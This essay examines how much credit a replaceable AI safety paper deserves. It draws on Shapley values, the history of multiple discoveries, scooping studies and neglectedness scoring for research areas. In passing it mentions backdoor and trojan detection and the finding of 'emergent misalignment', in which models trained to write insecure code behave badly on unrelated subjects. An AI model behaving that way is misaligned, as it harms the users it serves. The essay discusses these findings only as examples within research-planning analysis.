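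Counterfactual reasoning correctly implies that the third team should stay out, but it doesn't determine which team that should be. Each might wait for the others, or all might start at once. The teams need an agreement, and sharing credit can help them set its terms. Sempere proposes that when two donors cooperate, each gets credit for what it could have done alone plus half of the gain from cooperating, so neither loses by joining if there is a gain. Two safety labs could use the same rule to share credit after agreeing who will study what.

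Manheim eventually conceded to another critic that Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund. He still held that telling funders to "just model counterfactuals better" doesn't help them cooperate. He also pointed out that a large funder never really moves last, because others will respond to its choices next year.

### Prizes and retrospective funding

A funder that pays for results after the fact can spend more or less than a result is worth if it pays each group its counterfactual impact. For a result worth 10, it would pay two groups a total of 20 if both were needed, and nothing if either alone would have been enough. Shapley payments total 10 in both cases.

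They can also encourage waste. Suppose either group could find the result alone, at a cost of 4. If both do the work, each receives 5 and profits by 1, but together they have spent 8 on a result that either could have produced for 4. A prize of this kind would draw researchers towards crowded topics, which people who care about neglectedness want to avoid.

The division of credit also depends on who counts as a group. If a result needs A and B, each gets half the credit. If A splits into two labs, both of them necessary, each of the three groups gets a third, so A's people get two thirds in total. Sempere lists this as a defect of the rule, along with the large share it can give to people who do very little. For example, someone who hears about a project and phones the person who then does all the work gets half the credit if the call was necessary.

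People who did none of the work can also get credit. In an example from Sempere, a job produces 100 units of good and three equally qualified people apply for it. The employer gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two who aren't hired. If a prize committee paid for unused ability, every group that could plausibly have found the result would claim a share.

The committee could instead share the prize among groups that found the result independently. Newton and Leibniz would each get half the prize for calculus, whereas a simple counterfactual calculation would give both nothing. A group that only repeated the work after reading about it would get nothing. Sempere treats Parfit's rescuers similarly: five people who see the emergency at the same moment each get a fifth of the credit, but someone who joins only after seeing four on the platform gets none.

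Sempere distinguishes attributing a result from the social purposes of coordinating, rewarding, punishing and creating incentives, and warns that Shapley values are imperfect for those purposes. This seems right, because Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit for a finished result among its discoverers, but a prize also affects what people do next, so the funder has to consider how many groups it will attract.

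### What a replaceable paper deserves

To claim that a replaceable paper deserves no credit is to infer what its authors are owed from what the paper changed. Parfit gives a reason to resist this inference. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed the person. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and right because it belongs to a set that together benefits them.

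Sempere gives an example in which ten people each copy the language model GPT-2 and release it, and the first release is enough to do all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the total. Anyone who thinks these ten people share the blame should also be willing to share credit among ten groups that independently publish a useful defence. Sharing the blame also makes it harder to excuse speeding up AI research by saying that similar tools already existed, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did in their worked example.

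Sharing credit for past work doesn't give anyone a reason to add to it. Parfit imagines altruists pouring pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, and a latecomer who knows this has no moral reason to pour. If the latecomer pours anyway, the men would have had just as much water without any one of the altruists' pints. The earlier altruists still acted as they should have, because they had no reason to expect an extra pint.

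In the backdoor example, the head of the university group is like one of the earlier altruists when she publishes her test, and she would be like the latecomer if she went ahead with the follow-up.

Causing something is also different from affecting whether it happens. A published paper is the source of its result even if another group would soon have found it. Parfit accepts that, in the ordinary sense of "benefit", you benefit someone by saving his life even if somebody else was ready to do it. He denies only that you should count this benefit when deciding whom to save. So if credit means only counterfactual impact, a fully replaceable paper deserves none, but its authors may still deserve recognition.

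Two papers can have counterfactual impact together even if each has none on its own. Suppose one donor funds two safety groups that are about to find the same result, worth 10, and nobody else would have found it. Neither paper has any counterfactual impact, because the other group would have produced the result anyway. But the donor's programme has an impact of 10, because without it neither paper would exist. To value the programme, the donor has to imagine removing both papers at once. If mainstream machine learning would have produced the result just as soon, the programme's impact on that result is zero.

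## How often scientists make the same discovery independently

The credit figures so far rest on made-up numbers for how long someone else would take to reach the same result, two years on a busy topic and twenty on a quiet one. Sociologists and economists have studied how often scientists independently reach the same result for a century, mostly by looking at the natural sciences.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

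In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and in 1961 he analysed 264 of them from 1600 to 1950. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

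Merton also thought that discoveries with only one known discoverer were multiples in principle, meaning that somebody else would have made them if the first publication hadn't stopped the work. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be odd if nobody else were close to the same discovery. Another argument concerned Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them independently, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. This is unusually good evidence because scientists who didn't know of Cavendish's results had no reason to stop looking for them.

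The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) cannot show how common multiples are. The compilers looked for multiples and left out all other discoveries.

### Chance and inevitability

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples, explained them by chance. Suppose many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery, and on average m of them make it. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k discoverers is

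m^k × e^(-m) ÷ k!

If m is 1, then 37% of the possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. So multiples can be common even when scientists miss more than a third of what they could have found.

With m = 1, the model fits Merton's 264 cases well, except for discoveries with a lot of discoverers:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Cases the model predicts |
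|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found more discoveries made independently by many scientists than the Poisson model predicts in Merton's data, Simonton's data and two newer collections. The most likely reason is that some problems attract dozens of attempts and others almost none, so an average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to any particular paper.

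Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They searched 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without citing the earlier one it built on. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. As a check, they showed that a displacing paper and its predecessor usually belonged to the same field, but a field here can be as broad as molecular biology.

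The measure can also miss real cases of independent discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) gives the example of two co-discoverers' papers, one of which cites the other. When later papers cite both, the one that cites the other looks like a mere follow-up.

### Counting scooped projects

Estimating how often scientists duplicate each other's discoveries requires also counting the projects that nobody duplicated. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said that another researcher had scooped them (published the same result first) at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, which makes the chance of being scooped about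 2.5% per project.

The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it secret until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these deposits to find races, in which two teams independently worked out the structure of the same protein or a very similar one. They counted a race whenever the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. A team about to publish had roughly a 3% chance of losing a race, but the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance at 27% on average.

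In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013, and Irvine's came out two months earlier. On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years (just over four months) after the winner's. The study's design keeps this figure low, because the archive releases every structure within a year of deposit even if no paper appears.

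Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their experimental data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams' structures appeared 2.13 years later on average. That gap overstates how much time the winner saved, because the teams knew they had lost and changed their plans. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's structure to help solve their own. Without the winner, they would presumably have published sooner. In the data Hill and Stein compared, there were nearly two such teams for every team that lost after depositing, so the 5% figure leaves out a lot of competition. It also leaves out anyone who gave up before depositing.

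Clancy reviews several other counts. Of the new technical terms that caught on in evolutionary medicine, 5.6% first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers may have shared an author. Only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications were involved in disputes over who had invented something first.

Michaël Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, automated the search for simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side. He found 578, and a later version of the search found 10,927 pairs. These counts don't show how often simultaneous discovery happens, because the method finds a pair only if other scientists cite both papers often enough. But they do allow comparisons between discoverers. Bikard studied 39 discoveries that universities and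 companies had made at about the same time, and found that companies did more to turn the knowledge into technology. If that holds in AI, a safety result from a company might get into products sooner than the same result from a university, and losing the university's paper would matter less.

### How long a missed discovery stays missed

Credit depends on whether anyone else would have found the result if its discoverer had dropped it, which is different from whether the discoverer is scooped during the project. Clancy connects the two by assuming that a project takes a year and that the chance of somebody else publishing stays at 2% to 3% in every later year. Under those assumptions, the chance that nobody finds the result within twenty years is 54% to 67%. If projects take two years, it rises to 74% to 82%.

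These estimates could be far too low or too high, because publication normally stops anyone from rediscovering a result. Wars partly remove this problem by limiting what scientists on each side learn of the other's work. After the First World War began, scientists' citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' papers became less similar in subject each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

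Yet when Soviet mathematics reached the West, the total number of papers and citations in the field hardly changed. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

There is good evidence that important results are easier to replace. In Hill and Stein's data, papers from races received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other papers. One group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many deposits as the median group. Stein (2021) reports that structures with more scientific potential drew more competition, and that teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. So a rival team working on a popular problem may finish soon, but with a worse result.

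If an important result has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it stays missing for twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that science is fairly secure against losing its central ideas, but not its minor ones. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight, because few people look for them and it may be a long time before anyone tries again.

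### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Drawing on the literature on multiples, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2024 that they are worth studying to learn which parts of history would have happened anyway. But he advised researchers who want their own work to have counterfactual impact to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

One of his examples was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work was twenty years old and lacked the central ideas, and nobody seems to have come much closer in those twenty years. Another was special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics, but Albert Einstein supplied the interpretation.

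Special relativity is a doubtful example of a discovery that depended on one scientist, since Einstein said it was "ripe for discovery in 1905". General relativity looks like a stronger one. David Hilbert came within days of beating Einstein to its final equations, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had been developing since 1907. His near miss may therefore show only that someone else could have completed the last step, not that someone else could have developed the whole theory.

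A more general objection is that it is hard to verify that only one person was close to a discovery. Shannon and Einstein worked in fields where news travelled quickly, so others might have been close and stopped once they read the answer. Some near-discoveries never become public. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues published a model of how alien civilisations might expand through space. A reader of Wentworth's list shared a rough draft on the same subject from 2016, which he had abandoned because the result didn't seem significant and nobody he talked to was interested.

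Secret discoveries are better evidence than published ones because they don't discourage rivals. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms, kept his method of making lenses to himself, and other lensmakers took decades to catch up. In contrast, other scientists independently rediscovered results that Cavendish had left unpublished. The two cases suggest that Merton was wrong to treat every discovery as a multiple, but we can't estimate the proportion of multiples from them.

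Gregor Mendel's case raises a different problem for Wentworth's advice. Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and nobody else found them until several botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Hardly anyone used his laws in the meantime. So although Mendel is credited with discovering them first, genetics might have developed in much the same way without him.

Credit, then, depends on how much sooner people use a result. If developers ignore a safety paper until a company finds the same thing, the paper has not helped them, however original it was. This is a difficulty for anyone who follows Wentworth in choosing topics that nobody else is near, because few people will be ready to understand a paper on such a topic. The researcher may have to spend a lot of time persuading others to read it.

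### Parallel results in AI safety

At least one discovery in AI safety was plausibly made by only one group. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. One commenter on Wentworth's list, who had doubted that such a method could exist, reviewed the earlier work and judged that nobody else had been close to finding it.

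Near-ties are easy to find on busier topics. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, could find interpretable features in language models. Anthropic published much the same finding about three weeks later. Judged by date alone, the first paper made the finding public about three weeks sooner and the second made no difference, although Anthropic's study was more detailed and attracted far more attention.

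In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They had found this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, by accident. By June, OpenAI and a separate group of researchers had each traced the behaviour to particular directions in a model's internal activity, publishing within two weeks of each other. Clancy worries about findings like the original one, which few people would have thought to look for. Once it was public, its importance was obvious and groups competed to follow it up.

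These cases don't show how often scientists make the same discovery independently. Machine learning has nothing like the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can count the projects that researchers dropped after reading a rival's preprint.

### Applying the rates to a safety paper

If the rates from the natural sciences held for AI safety, with a 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year, a paper would keep 0.88 of its credit under a fixed five-year deadline. The paper on the busy topic kept only 0.08, but that assumed a 39% chance of rediscovery in the first year. Some AI topics may be that crowded, but such a steep discount needs evidence about the particular topic, because the general history of science doesn't support it.

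Machine learning moves faster than most of these fields. The 2.5% chance is per project, so if a project takes three months instead of a year, the chance becomes about 10% per year, and the paper's credit falls to 0.60.

The average paper is also a poor guide to which papers are most valuable. Suppose a minor paper is worth 1 and has a 2.5% yearly chance of rediscovery, while an important paper is worth 20 and has a 10% chance. With a deadline five years away, discounting for the chance of rediscovery leaves the minor paper worth 0.88 and the important one 11.8. The important paper is easier to replace but still has thirteen times the counterfactual impact, so avoiding it for fear of being scooped would be a mistake.

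Scooping studies also count only close duplicates. A protein structure has one right answer, but as Hill and Stein observe, two economics papers on the minimum wage can use different methods and settings and both be worth reading. Most safety papers are more like the economics papers, so exact duplicates should be rarer than in structural biology. But a developer who wants to catch backdoors can use any test that works, even one very different from the university group's. Someone might therefore soon have met the same need even if nobody would ever have written the same paper.

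## How neglectedness is measured and scored

To measure how neglected a problem is, you first have to decide whose work counts. Direct effort is work by people trying to solve the problem, while indirect effort is work that helps solve it but is done for some other reason. For example, a developer who needs to catch backdoors might get a working test from engineers who have never thought about existential risk.

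For some problems, the indirect effort is much larger than the direct effort. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Only a few institutes try to prevent its causes, but biomedical research as a whole gets far more money and probably produces most of the progress on ageing.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and how much of it helps is even harder to judge. It accounts for indirect effort when it scores solvability, by asking how much of the problem would be solved by doubling direct effort. If outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling direct effort will solve less.

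Suppose 100 people work directly on a problem, and the useful part of everyone else's work is equivalent to another 900 people. Suppose also that each doubling of the total effort solves 10% of the problem. Doubling the direct effort alone takes the total from 1,000 to 1,100, which solves only about 1.4%. A judge who multiplies neglectedness by solvability can then get four different answers for what one more person would achieve:

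| Effort counted for neglectedness | Effort doubled for solvability | Increase from one more person | Solved by a doubling | Solved by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 1% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| All | All | 0.1% | 10% | 0.010% |
| All | Direct | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0014% |
| Direct | All | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |

The first two rows roughly agree, as 80,000 Hours says they should when the judge is consistent. The third row counts the outsiders' work twice and the fourth leaves it out, and their results differ by a factor of about seventy.

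A reviewer can easily make the third row's mistake with a safety paper by counting one fact three times. If companies have many people working on robustness, the reviewer might mark a robustness paper down for that, again because those people have already solved the easy problems, and a third time because one of them would soon have written the paper.

A paper can get credit twice for being on a topic that hardly anyone works on. It scores high for neglectedness, and also for tractability (or "solvability") because the easy problems are still there. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability by qualitative judgement, which allows this double counting. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, from 2017, replaced that with the definition based on a doubling of resources. If every doubling achieves about the same amount, a field doesn't score higher on solvability just because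 it is small.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay responding to the new definitions, argues that 80,000 Hours still gives neglectedness more weight than it has justified. Neglectedness can dominate the total score. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 for neglectedness and one with 1,000 gets 6. It adds up the scores and treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call. The seventyfold gap in the table comes to 3.7 points, so inconsistent counting alone could nearly produce a difference that 80,000 Hours would treat as more than a close call.

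### Leech's estimate of academic work

In 2018 Seb Farquhar estimated total spending on AI safety at $9.09 million, leaving out people who worked on subjects such as verification or transparency for other reasons. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that figures like this made the field look more neglected than it was. He tried to estimate how much academics were contributing to AI safety unintentionally.

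Leech began with the academic computer scientists who worked on AI, of whom he thought there were between 84,000 and 103,000. He then estimated how much of their work was relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

- C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, which means making systems able to do more.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, which means making existing systems safe.
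- CS is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, the problem of controlling far more advanced systems.

The first term covers useful work by people trying to improve capabilities. Leech's classic example is robustness, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less capable and less safe. The second term covers useful work by people already trying to make existing systems safe.

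With made-up values of 0.8 for C, 0.05 for S, and 0.1 for both CS and SL, the first term is 0.008 and the second is 0.005, so 1.3% of the work is relevant. Out of 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,170 people. Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 234 people. A roundup of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the effective altruism movement. On these numbers, academics would have contributed about twice as much as those researchers.

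The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both terms. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps in the long term, the 234 becomes 23. Leech acknowledged that SL would be close to zero if the two kinds of safety were separate problems. He used an online calculator that handles ranges instead of single values, and got a very wide interval. After reading the responses, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair.

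Buck Shlegeris replied that the discount should be larger. He thought safety-motivated groups had done something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, because alignment probably needs people concentrating on it. On the illustrative numbers, the academics' 30% would equal the work of about 47 people, a discount of 96%. He also noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades and then named two from safety-motivated groups in recent years that seemed more significant than any of them. Leech answered that the nine were just ones he had happened to come across. Another commenter was unsure whether not knowing about existential risk made a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. Applied to the 1,170 academics, that range leaves the equivalent of between 23 and 1,053 people.

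Benjamin Todd pointed out that most causes get indirect help, so counting it changes their ranking only if AI safety gets more than the others. Another reader made a similar point, that animal welfare isn't crowded just because thousands of academics study animals. These replies are good for choosing which cause to support, but they don't help with valuing a paper, which depends on how many people might have produced the same result. Leech himself said that the absolute amount of indirect help mattered for replaceability.

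The reader who brought up animal welfare had also argued that outsiders would do the work, but explained that this meant future rather than current work. This reply matters more because a paper keeps its credit only until somebody else would have found the result, and that person may not have started yet. The reader agreed with Leech that outsiders would do more over time, but thought they might be companies rather than academics. Leech expected growth because solving safety problems becomes more commercially valuable as systems become more capable, and because companies don't want to be liable for the harm their products cause.

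So far the number of papers has grown about as he expected, mostly outside the safety organisations and funders listed in the 2026 conference count. This growth doesn't show whether the papers reduce existential risk, and Leech's overlap parameters are still guesses.

### Scores for research areas

Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, rated twelve research areas with one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Eight of them are below, with the dots as numbers:

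| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Reason for the neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need) | 3 | 3 | 2 | A handful of people work on it |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | The area is new |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Few researchers |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Security researchers lack computing power |
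| Anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Many researchers, but far fewer citations than robustness |
| Trojans (hidden backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 | The field is five years old, with much left to do |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Numerous researchers |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 | A large and well-funded community |

Nine of the twelve areas get full marks for importance, and eight get two dots for tractability. So the areas differ mostly in neglectedness, which is also the factor most likely to go out of date. Hendrycks and Woodside gave honest AI three dots but expected it to become less neglected soon, because it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in the idea. Their scores were for 2022 only, whereas Critch had also forecast how neglected each of his areas would be in 2030.

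The reasons in the last column measure different things. Some are about the number of researchers, and others are about citations or the age of the field. A shortage of computing power isn't really a measure of neglect, since a field can have plenty of researchers and too few computers. Power-averseness got its tractability score because easy problems remain when almost nobody has worked on an area, which is also why it got three dots for neglectedness.

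The difference between direct and indirect effort also matters here. A commenter asked how cooperative AI could be so neglected when Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. In this research, several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and sometimes learn to cooperate. The three dots make sense if Hendrycks and Woodside were counting only people who study cooperation to reduce existential risk. But anyone asking whether a particular result on cooperation would have appeared anyway has to consider the multi-agent papers too.

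A crowded area can also contain neglected approaches. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* uses the example of climate change, which gets a great deal of attention, though only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests. Hendrycks and Woodside mention similar gaps in adversarial robustness, where academics rarely study large systems because they can't afford the computing. A commenter on Leech's essay, who was bringing AI models into hospitals, described a gap in transparency research. The commenter thought that at least 90% of the research on explaining models did very little to show how the models worked, and that research on their mechanisms was still very neglected.

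Almost any paper looks neglected if its topic is described narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that someone with a motive could change a score by redefining the problem. A paper's topic is best defined by the need the paper meets. For example, a new backdoor test may be the only one of its kind, but if developers would have been just as safe with an ordinary one, its neglectedness should be scored by how neglected backdoor tests are in general.

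### The Center for AI Safety's weights

A topic with three dots for neglectedness must be more neglected than a topic with one, but the table doesn't show by how much. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, assigned numbers to some of the same topics. It had commissioned models of the cost-effectiveness of its programmes for students and researchers. The models measured benefits in years of research, weighted by the researcher's type and ability and the topic's relevance.

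Relevance was measured against an hour of research on adversarial robustness, which counted as 1. An hour on trojans counted as 10 and an hour on power-averseness as 100, while an hour on topics with little bearing on AI safety counted as 0.1 or 0. In the models, an hour of a professor's time was also worth ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's time was worth a tenth of a research scientist's hour.

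In the table of dots, robustness, trojans and power-averseness all have three dots for importance and two for tractability, but they have one, two and three dots respectively for neglectedness. Each extra neglectedness dot goes with a tenfold increase in weight. This may be partly a coincidence, since there are only three topics and the Center defined relevance as the rate at which it would trade an hour on one topic for an hour on another. But how much an hour achieves depends on how many other people are already working on the topic, so a weight of this kind seems bound to reflect neglectedness. Multiplying these weights by a separate neglectedness score would probably count it twice.

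The weights had a large effect on the results. The modellers estimated 390 weighted research years per million dollars for a real competition to detect trojans and 9,900 for a hypothetical one on power-averseness, a gap due mostly to the difference in weight. They warned that two plausible views about relevance could lead to estimates more than a thousand times apart.

The models also accounted for neglectedness by discounting research by 20% for each year later it came, mainly because new topics tend to grow exponentially and are most neglected at the start. Under this discount, early work is valuable partly because it attracts other researchers.

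The weights are for choosing where to put the next hour of work. They don't show that a power-averseness paper deserves a hundred times as much credit as a robustness paper, since either paper may contain an important result or nothing new.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 100 on related policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, and 45 non-technical ones with about 490. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, which would take it to roughly 750 in 2026.

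Counts of people at organisations known for AI safety mostly measure direct effort. They leave out many academics and several Chinese groups. They can also count too few or too many people at the groups they include. One count listed ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there thought there were about 18. The same count listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

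AI safety research fellowships expected between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, several times the field's technical staff in 2025. Some will leave the field, and many are junior and need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce. Even so, a topic that suits a beginner's three-month project is unlikely to stay neglected for long.

For individual topics, paper counts are more useful than headcounts. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) links to about 800 pieces of work, found by going through a year of alignment preprints and forum posts. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, 13 on testing how well they carry out long tasks by themselves, and only six on testing whether they have dangerous knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The count of six may understate the relevant work,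 because methods in some of the 34 general papers might also work for weapons.

Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The estimates for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

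Funding totals are also hard to define. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025 at $409 million, rather than $351 million, because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. Grants can cover several years, so the money committed in 2026 is not what researchers will spend that year. For example, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. Philanthropic totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

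On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field with $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, about where AI safety was in 2018. With roughly a thousand staff and more than a billion dollars, AI safety now scores about 6 for people and slightly under 4 for money. 80,000 Hours would use the lower score, which makes the field about a hundred times less neglected than in 2018. That probably overstates the change for research. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so for now the number of researchers is a better guide to how much work gets done. By that measure, the field is about ten times less neglected.

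### Small headcounts and irreplaceable results

How soon someone else would have found a result depends on how many people were looking and on how likely each was to find it. If five groups each have a 10% chance of finding a result in a given year, the yearly rate is about 0.5, the same as for the busy topic in the credit formulas. If a hundred groups each have a 0.05% chance, the rate is 0.05, the same as for the quiet topic. With a fixed deadline five years away, a paper keeps 0.08 of its credit on the topic with five groups and 0.78 on the topic with a hundred.

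People in a small field may well be looking for the same things, since they read the same forums and apply to the same funders. Two groups published results on sparse autoencoders within three weeks of each other in 2023, when the technical field had only a few hundred full-time researchers.

A paper's credit also depends on how many researchers join the topic after publication, which a headcount on publication day doesn't capture. Suppose five researchers work on a topic and each has a 1% chance of finding a certain result in a given year. If nobody joins them, a paper reporting that result now keeps 0.78 of its credit with the five-year deadline. If their number doubles every year, reaching 160 by the end, the paper keeps only 0.11.

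A topic can also have few researchers because the problem looks easy and nobody has needed the answer yet. A company that needed the answer might find it in a month with engineers who were never counted as safety researchers.

A small headcount is still some evidence that a result would have been slow to arrive, especially if the topic has stayed small for years while people knew about it. But the field's total headcount doesn't always reveal a gap in one subject. Another commenter on Leech's essay pointed out that only some parts of safety can substitute for each other. If a safe system needs both alignment and robustness, a thousand extra people working on robustness won't replace a missing result on alignment.

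## Predicting which safety topics others will study anyway

Researchers who join a topic later can also make a paper replaceable, so anyone who discounts replaceable papers needs to forecast how many researchers will join the topic as well as count those already working on it.

Predicting how many people will work on a topic can matter more than counting how many do now. With a deadline fixed at five years, a paper on a quiet topic keeps 0.78 of its credit, or 0.61 if twice as many people turn out to be working on the topic already. If companies take up the topic and raise the yearly rate of rediscovery from 0.05 to 0.5, the paper keeps 0.50 of its credit when they arrive after four years and only 0.20 when they arrive after two. If a judge thinks companies are equally likely to arrive in two years or never, the credit averages 0.49.

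Two published forecasts are detailed enough to check. Andrew Critch made one in 2020 for ten research areas, and three researchers made another in 2024 for eleven.

### Critch's forecast for 2030

Critch scored each area out of ten, separately, for how much it helps prevent existential catastrophe, how much people learn by working in it, and how neglected it was or would be in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table leaves out robustness and starts with the areas he expected to be most neglected in 2030.

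| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (basic theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
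| Side-effect minimisation (avoiding harm to other things during a task) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On these scores, interpretability and agent foundations were about equally neglected in 2015. Critch expected interpretability to become less neglected than agent foundations because companies would need it. Developers who understand their systems can improve them faster, and he thought a lack of understanding would hold up many companies' products. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he said that transparency was not yet profitable but would be. Companies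 weren't yet advertising for "transparency engineers", and he told listeners that anyone who started then would be in high demand in ten years.

Agent foundations had no such customers. Critch estimated that the small staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made about half of the world's progress on the subject. Academic work on it hadn't grown much, and he didn't expect it to, although he said posts like his might change that. A forecast that a topic will stay neglected can turn out wrong because it attracts people to the topic.

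Interpretability's rank depends heavily on the year chosen. Critch doesn't multiply his scores, but multiplying helpfulness by the 2020 neglect score would put interpretability second of the nine areas, behind accountability. Using the 2030 neglect score would drop it to joint fifth.

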